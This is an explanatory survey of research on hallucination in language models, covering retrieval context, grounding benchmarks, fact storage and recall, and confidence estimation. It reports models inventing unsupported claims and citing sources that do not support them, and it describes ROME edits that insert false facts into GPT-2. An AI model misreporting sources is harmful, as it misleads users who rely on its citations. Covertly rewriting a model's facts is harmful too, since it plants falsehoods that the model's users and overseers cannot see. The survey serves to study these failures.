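A search often returns text that is on the right subject but does not answer the question, much like the passages behind SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it, whether or not that answer is true. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

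This definition needs no reference answer, so a system can apply it while answering. Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled 115 difficult examples with 93% accuracy. Joren and colleagues then used the model to sort the questions in three open-book datasets by whether their context was sufficient. In Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of questions had insufficient context.

Models abstained less often when they had documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this decline is desirable, because some of the documents supplied the answer. But with insufficient context, all the models often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained, and even with sufficient context they were usually wrong more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text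 may raise a model's confidence.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model had already learned the answer in training, or it combined a fact from the documents with one it had learned. For example, when the question was which role an actress had played in the television series *Married... with Children*, the documents identified the actress and the model supplied the role.

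Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the answering model's own confidence. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. In the better cases, this raised accuracy on the questions it answered by 2 to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. The method did not help Gemma 27B, a smaller Google model, on Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time. They also trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but those models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

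### Claims that go beyond the documents

Even when the documents contain the answer, a long response can add claims that they don't support. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, tests for this by giving a model a document and asking for a long response about it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the grading in which one judge checks that the response covers every part of the request, and another checks that the document supports every claim. Without the first check, a response of one supported sentence would get full marks. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* urges caution about Google's broader benchmark of factual accuracy because Google's own model ranked first, but credits the company with keeping some questions private and accepting outside models.

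Newer models do well on narrower tests. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) measured how often models avoided inventing a figure missing from a long document. Over 204 questions, GPT-5.5 succeeded 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder task, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model writes two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. For the first three subjects, a judge takes up to five claims from each response, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist, is cited with the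 wrong details or doesn't support the claim. For programming, a whole response fails if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist.

These are the hallucination rates of the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
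| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search, and so did Claude on programming. A true claim with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination, so fewer than 30% of Claude's statements may have been false. The judge agreed with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

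Errors also carried over within a conversation. Outside programming, hallucination rates tended to rise in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first response reappeared later. The model's earlier response was part of its input, so a false reference could influence the next answer just as a false document could.

### Does search make learned knowledge unimportant?

If a system can look up every fact, what the model learned in training may not matter much. Results on short questions support this view. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. About 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, so there was little room left to improve. The experiment with world leaders also supports this view, because replacing the index was enough to change the facts in the system's answers.

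Fan and colleagues argue that web search does not solve the problem. Their results show that a model can find the right source and still misreport it. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Better retrieval would not have prevented this error, because the model had already found the right paper.

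That argument is about careful reading, however, and doesn't show that a model needs to have memorized facts. *ClashEval* and *Sufficient Context* provide better evidence that it does. A model has to know roughly what a normal dose is to reject a document that gives ten times as much, and it may need to supply a fact that the documents leave out. A system that searches only when needed must also judge when its own knowledge is inadequate.

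This judgment is difficult when the subject is obscure. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. Models gave false answers more often about the real works and abstained more often on the invented ones. The researchers suggest that a model's training data usually contains some trace of a real work, which is enough to prompt a guess but not to get the details right.

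Search can replace most stored facts for short questions that a reliable page answers directly. Its advantage is smaller when the answer must combine several sources or when the sources may be wrong.

### Quotations and citations

Citations don't make an answer faithful, but they give the user somewhere to check it. Fan and colleagues measured separately how often the cited source was wrong and how often it failed to support the claim. These are the rates for questions about research papers:

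| Model | Source missing or wrong | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, more than nine in ten citations pointed to a real source with the right details. A user who only checked that the source existed would find few problems, even though GPT-5.2's sources didn't support about half of its claims. This is partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they may have cited papers after seeing only a summary. Claude also cited encyclopedias, which are easier to open and read, more often than GPT-5.2 did.

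A verbatim quotation makes the check easier. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, and the user can read one sentence instead of a whole paper. Quoting in effect adds an extractive step to a generative answer. It has the same limit as a span reader, so a person or a second model still has to check whether the quotation supports the claim.

### Training a model to stay with the text

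Reflection AI tried to build faithfulness into Beam, a 501-billion-parameter language model whose weights anyone can download. The company used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Two sets of tasks targeted faithfulness, mostly with inputs longer than 32,000 tokens.

The first set adapts FACTS Grounding. A language model writes a request for a long response about a Wikipedia article or web page, such as a summary or a list of advantages and disadvantages. For longer inputs, the developers combined 2 to 40 documents on the same topic. Some questions require comparing facts across documents, and others require four to seven steps of searching and calculation. The two judges described above score the response for completeness and for support.

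Judges become less reliable as the input gets longer, so the second set avoids them. A program computes the correct answer from a database table, then writes the relevant facts into documents and adds other facts as distractions. With a table of bridges, for example, the question might be which county opened the most bridges after 1890. The model has to find the entries in the text and count them, but the grader only has to compare the result with the answer from the table. This makes grading exact, but it works only for questions with a definite answer and can't detect an invented detail, such as a made-up mayor, in an otherwise correct paragraph.

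After training that included both sets, Beam answered 67% of the questions in LongBench-v2, a test on long documents, compared with 53.7% for human experts working under a 15-minute limit. This is good evidence that Beam can find and use information in long texts. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a correct answer on such a test doesn't show how often the model adds unsupported claims. Many other kinds of training also contributed to the score. (Reflection AI trained Beam separately to abstain when it has no document and doesn't know the answer.)

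### Models that learn few facts

A more radical approach keeps facts out of the weights. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced names in the training text with placeholders that give only a type and a number, such as "PERSON184". "Dante was born in Florence" would become something like "PERSON1 was born in PLACE1". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but not across documents, so the model can learn how sentences about birthplaces work without learning where Dante was born. Numbers and dates stay in the text. When someone asks a question, a program replaces the names in the question and passage, the model answers, and the program restores the names in the answer.

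The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect, with up to 3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text. They then trained each model further on the tasks it would face. These are the results for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters and the most training text:

| Measure | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book accuracy | 33.8% | 3.7% |
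| SQuAD, closed-book accuracy | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, accuracy with the passage | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Natural Questions, accuracy with a passage | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Ranking of right answers above wrong ones | 0.768 | 0.806 |

Closed-book recall almost disappeared, although the program had missed an estimated 13% of the names. When given a passage, the knowledgeless model did better, and its confidence was also more informative. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence of a group of answers and the share of them that are right. The ranking score is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

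The advantage was larger when the models had to use passages from a Wikipedia search. In a pair trained on 10 billion tokens, the knowledgeless model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary one, and 63.4 on TriviaQA, compared with 52.8. It also abstained more often, at 19% compared with 11% on Natural Questions and 17% compared with 10% on TriviaQA. When searching was optional, the knowledgeless model searched for 56% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 41% for the ordinary one, and its rate of unsupported answers was 13.2%, compared with 21.5%.

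Cohen and colleagues also tried disturbing the training text in other ways, such as hiding random words or shuffling names, but these helped only slightly. The gains therefore don't seem to come from making training harder in general. But the placeholders may also help by labelling every name as a person, a place or some other type, which makes it easier to match a name to a "who" or "where" question.

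These models are also weak at reading comprehension by any recent standard. BERT had an F1 of 91 on SQuAD in 2018, far above the 56.7% accuracy here, even allowing for the different measure. A weak model may gain more than a strong one from having no memorized answers. Nobody has yet tested the method at the scale of a commercial assistant.

The method would also remove a defense against false documents. If a passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, the knowledgeless model receives a placeholder instead of the country's name, just as it would if the passage named Germany, so it cannot detect the error. In *ClashEval*, Claude Opus rejected false documents in favor of its own correct answer 58.5% of the time, which was possible only because it had learned the answer in training.

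## How facts are stored in a model and why recall fails (2021 onward)

The largest models in *NanoKnow* answered little more than a quarter of the Natural Questions whose answers appeared in their training text. The models may never have stored the other facts, or they may have stored them in a form that the questions did not retrieve. The user sees a wrong answer in both cases. To tell the two failures apart, researchers either examine the network while it recalls a fact or ask for the same fact in several ways.

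### One fact on its way through the network

GPT-2 completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The network keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates all the lists in a series of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. Each layer adds two contributions to a token's list:

new list = old list + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward part works on one token's list at a time. In GPT models, attention can reach only earlier tokens. The name "Space Needle" ends with the token "le", so the list at "le" can draw on the whole name but not on the later words "is in the city of". The information gathered there therefore has to be useful for any question about the Space Needle.

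Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 three times on each of 1,000 facts. The first run was normal, and in the second they added random noise to the subject's tokens to make the subject hard to identify. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the model's internal state at one token and layer to its normal value. If this brings back the right answer, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward contributions mattered much more than attention.

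Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, switched off parts of the network instead, and found three steps:

1. **The network gathers facts about the subject.** Early feed-forward layers add related information to the list at the subject's last token. When the researchers translated the list for "Iron Man" back into words, the top ones included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off these layers removed about 88% of such related words.
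2. **The relation reaches the end of the prompt.** Attention carries information from words such as "is in the city of" to the last token. Blocking this cut the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
3. **The network reads out the answer.** In later layers, attention at the last token picks the requested attribute out of the subject's list. Blocking this cut the probability by up to 60%.

For 68.2% of the facts, the answer was the top word in at least one attention contribution at the last token. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own list, so attention was selecting it and not just copying the most prominent word. The other third of the facts may be recalled in a different way. Geva and colleagues tested only facts that the models got right, so their results are only indirect evidence of how recall fails.

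### Rewriting a fact

Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the middle feed-forward layers might store facts like a lookup table. The vector representing the subject acts as a key *k*, which the layer's weights *W* turn into a value *v* that holds facts about the subject, so that *Wk* = *v*. Their editing method, ROME, finds a new value *v*\* that makes the model give a different answer, then changes the weights so that *Wk* = *v*\* while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

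They used this to insert false facts into GPT-2. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with a paraphrase. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the correct answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary retraining on the new statement lowered that share to 40.4%. After an edit that moved the physicist Pierre Curie into medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit affected more than the one statement, but the model also made up a new detail.

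Such edits can work even when they don't change the layer where the fact appears to be stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared how well edits worked with where Meng's noise test located each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the results of the noise test raised this only to 94.8%. Edits to layer 6 almost always succeeded, even for facts that the test located elsewhere.

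Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply a fact, but the original fact may have come from other layers. They still consider the noise test good evidence of where the network carries information. Where the facts are stored is less certain, and Geva and colleagues found that the attention weights also contain some links between subjects and answers.

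### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. The count is rough, because only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample had information relevant to the question.

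Questions about rare facts do not appear to be harder in themselves, because people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest training documents. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the higher accuracy.

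In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views as a simpler measure of popularity. Their dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as a film's director or a person's birthplace. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion 16%, and a late version of GPT-3 19%.

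Retrieval helped most with these rare subjects. Adding a retrieved paragraph corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of all questions but made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions it corrected, but for only 14% of those it made wrong. A system that retrieved text only for questions about less popular subjects reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best system that treated every question the same way.

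Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks far too pessimistic about what models can store, though rare facts remain harder to recall.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave a model the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

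This fits the way recall seems to work. If training attaches the film to the tokens of Barrington's name, the model has nothing to retrieve when a question starts from the film. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so linking the Space Needle to Seattle does not link Seattle to the Space Needle.

How well a model recalls facts in reverse order depends heavily on how it was trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal test, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0%. A modified training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and also found large gains on reversal tasks.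 They argue that more web text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

### Text that a model can recite but not use

BART had earlier filled in hidden answers in SQuAD passages but failed most questions about the same facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this kind of failure with invented biographies so that they could control all the training text about each person. A model could memorize a biography and still fail questions about it, even after training on questions about other people. To answer them, it had to be trained on the same facts in varied wordings or sentence orders. That variety tended to make the model associate the facts with the person's name, which is the cue a question provides.

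### How much fits in the weights

Researchers measure a model's storage capacity in bits. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so identifying a birthplace among 1,024 equally likely cities takes 10 bits. Later in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the birthplace would take five parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

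Other estimates of storage capacity differ. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which the models could only memorize, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

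These figures describe how much a model can store if training repeats the material often enough. Capacity limits small models, but it is a weak explanation for why the largest ones miss a fact that Wikipedia states plainly.

### Facts that a model stored but does not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that leave traces inside a model but don't appear in its answers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers and estimates whether a given answer is right.

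They measure knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates include two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. Its probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

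On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. Some of these cases may be due to luck, and a probe's success doesn't prove that the model could use the information. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, largely because the right answer was often not among them.

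Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, extended the question to much larger models, using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as stored if the model can usually supply it after reading the article up to where the fact appears, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. It counts as known if the model usually answers all four test questions correctly, two in each direction.

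GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but failed recall caused a growing share of the remaining errors.

Rare facts and reversed questions again caused the most trouble. In this table, the recall figures cover only facts that the model had stored:

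| Model and type of fact or question | Stored | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, most-viewed fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, least-viewed fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, same direction as the article | | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reversed | | 74% | about 93% |

When the questions were multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The models could recognize reversed answers that they often failed to produce, which suggests that the reversal curse in these models is at least partly a problem of recall.

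The definitions make the gap look larger. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The article text, typically about 100 words, may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Wikipedia is also the easiest case, since developers almost certainly train on it. The share of stored facts is probably much lower for subjects that only a few obscure pages cover.

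### What reasoning recovers

In the reasoning-trained models that Calderon and colleagues tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and only 5% to 20% of those not stored. This difference is good evidence that the test for storage measures something real. It is surprising that reasoning helps at all, because a question such as where Oasis played their first show has no steps to work through.

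Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons, one of which is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Even this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected set of SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from Wikidata. Very long filler made results worse.

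The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then turned reasoning off and supplied the recalled facts, with any statement of the answer removed, and the model again answered correctly. When they supplied meaningless filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

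But the model may invent the related facts too. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, which explains part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

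Reasoning improves recall but does not make a model more likely to abstain when recall fails. In *AbstentionBench*, two reasoning models abstained far less often on unanswerable questions than the non-reasoning models they were based on.

### Why a failed lookup still produces a name

In experiments by Geva and colleagues, information about the subject and information about the relation reached the end of the prompt separately. A relation such as "is in the city of" can still make city names likely when the subject contributes nothing useful. The invented example below simplifies this by adding a score from each source and converting the totals into probabilities with the formula that span readers use.

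| Next word | Score from the relation | Score from the subject | Probability with both | Probability if the subject adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Paris | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1% | 35% |
| Seattle | 2.0 | 6.0 | 97% | 8% |
| purple | −3.0 | 0.0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The probabilities must add up to 100%, so when the lookup fails, the probability Seattle would have had goes to other cities. The model then writes "London" in the same kind of sentence it would have used for "Seattle". Mallen and colleagues saw this pattern in PopQA, where models often fell back on the most common answer of the right type, such as "red" when asked for a color. A partly successful lookup can produce a more convincing mistake, such as naming the seventh king of Nepal instead of the tenth.

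A model writes "I don't know" only if that continuation becomes more probable than an answer such as "London". An internal signal that the subject is unfamiliar can raise that probability, but the model can still answer when it fails to recall the fact.

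## Whether a model can tell what it does not know (2022 onward)

Even when a wrong answer reads just like a right one, the network may hold information about how unreliable the answer is, as GPT-2's probabilities showed in 2019. Researchers have since tried five main ways to extract this information, and these methods don't all measure the same thing.

| Method | How it works | What the result measures |
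|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | How likely the model was to write this exact wording |
| Second question | Show the model an answer, ask if it is true, and read the probability of "true" | How the model rates that particular answer |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model to write down its confidence | Which figure the model tends to write in such a case |
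| Repeated answers | Ask the same question many times and compare the answers | How much the answer depends on random choices of words |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the network's internal numbers | How closely the internal state resembles those behind earlier right answers |

Methods that use stated percentages or repeated answers need only the text a model writes. The other methods need access to its probabilities or internal numbers, which companies don't always provide.

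### Asking a model to grade its answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all the experiments used base models.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022) began with multiple-choice questions, because a model splits the probability of a freely worded answer among paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". When the options are lettered, each answer is a single token. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

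But a model can choose the best option on a list without knowing whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. The largest model chose the new option too rarely, even when given 20 worked examples. Models from 2026 had similar trouble with the Arctic science questions whose correct option was missing.

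For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then asked it whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They call the probability of "(A)" P(True). Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved when the prompt included 20 examples of graded answers, and also when the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them. In one illustration, the model is asked who the third US president was, its attempts are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, and it has to judge "James Monroe". The list shows that the model also gave other answers, including Jefferson twice.

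Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. But models of every size were worse at judging answers from larger models than those from smaller ones, because a capable model's mistakes are usually plausible.

### Predicting success before answering

The same researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability of answering it correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the model learned to predict about 67% for that question.

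The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions ranked questions it usually got right above those it usually got wrong, on trivia and on other tasks. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
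| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing the last word of a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone helped somewhat on every other task, but the confidence percentages were often far off, mostly too low. A confidence threshold that worked for trivia would therefore have withheld many good answers on other tasks.

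A high P(IK) could also mean only that a question is easy for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. Each model had some information about its own knowledge, but the differences of 5 and 7 points are small, and much of the score probably reflects general difficulty.

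P(IK) also changed when the prompt included a document, although the training questions came without any. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. A system could use such a score to decide when to search. But the score is not a reliable check on the search results, because misleading hints for mathematics problems also partly fooled the models.

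### Calibration before and after post-training

The post-training that assistants go through can change these probabilities. In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce responses people preferred, and its probabilities were far too extreme. They corrected most of the problem on three tests by raising the temperature, the number the software divides all the scores by before turning them into probabilities. At their setting of 2.5, a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes about 76% to 24%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model had kept much of its information about which answers were better.

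OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the comparison on a much stronger model, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it, but a gap of about 7 percentage points still leaves the probabilities useful. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam questions where its average confidence was 96%. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% at a similar level of confidence.

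These figures come from multiple-choice tests, where the model chooses from a few lettered answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined calibration by meaning, counting differently worded versions of an answer as one. Base models were well calibrated in this sense, including those with a billion parameters or fewer.

The same study compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further to imitate example responses, and one that then also went through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Only the version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, so miscalibration seems to depend on the kind of post-training. Imitation training rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs in the examples, which preference training does not require. Writing out a chain of reasoning before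 the answer could also break calibration. The researchers theorize that a model is calibrated only when it can in effect predict, before it starts to write, the mix of answers it would give.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question avoids the need for the model to judge itself. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this method to look for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons. Given identical instructions, one model sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C as the protein variant targeted by the drug sotorasib, and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D.

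Their method has three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the question several times (ten in most of the experiments), with random choices among the likely tokens.
2. **Group by meaning.** A second language model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. If they do, they go into the same group.
3. **Compute the entropy.** In the simpler version, *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, with the sum running over the groups. The full version weights the answers by their probabilities.

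Suppose a model answers five times, without a passage, when the invented Ostrey Bridge opened:

| Sampled answer | Group |
|---|---|
| 1891 | A |
| It opened in 1891. | A |
| The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1891. | A |
| It opened in 1894. | B |
| The bridge opened in 1904. | C |

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and ln 5, or about 1.61, if each meant something different. A program that compared only the exact text would count five different answers and give an entropy of 1.61, the same as for a model that named five different years.

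Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, without supplying passages. Semantic entropy ranked a right answer as more certain than a wrong one 79.0% of the time on average. The figure was 69.8% for P(True), 69.1% for entropy based on wording, and 68.7% for a probe trained on graded answers. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in current models.

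The grouping step can fail too. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups and reported a confabulation, although they were consistent.

For long responses, a program first breaks the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The model then answers those questions several times. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

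The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all five answers had been "1894", the entropy would be 0, exactly as for five correct answers. A model can learn a common misconception from its training text and repeat it as consistently as a fact. Farquhar and colleagues counted such errors in their tests, and semantic entropy still did best, which suggests that a large share of those models' errors were arbitrary. That share may well be different in later models.

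### Features that mark a subject as familiar

These methods show that information about reliability exists but not where it comes from. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for its source inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal numbers into a small set of active "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name.

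"Do I Know This Entity?" tested a language model on basketball players, films, songs and cities. It counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Across all four types of subject, some of the model's internal features were active almost exclusively on known subjects, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. One feature responded to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Wilson Brown" (an invented player) and "Turquoise Submarine" (an invented song).

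To test whether the features affect answers, the researchers strengthened or removed them while the assistant version of the smaller Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, answered 100 questions about unknown subjects:

- With the "unknown" feature strengthened, the model declined to answer almost every time. It could even decline to answer about a famous player.
- With the "unknown" feature removed from the weights, it declined far less often than usual.
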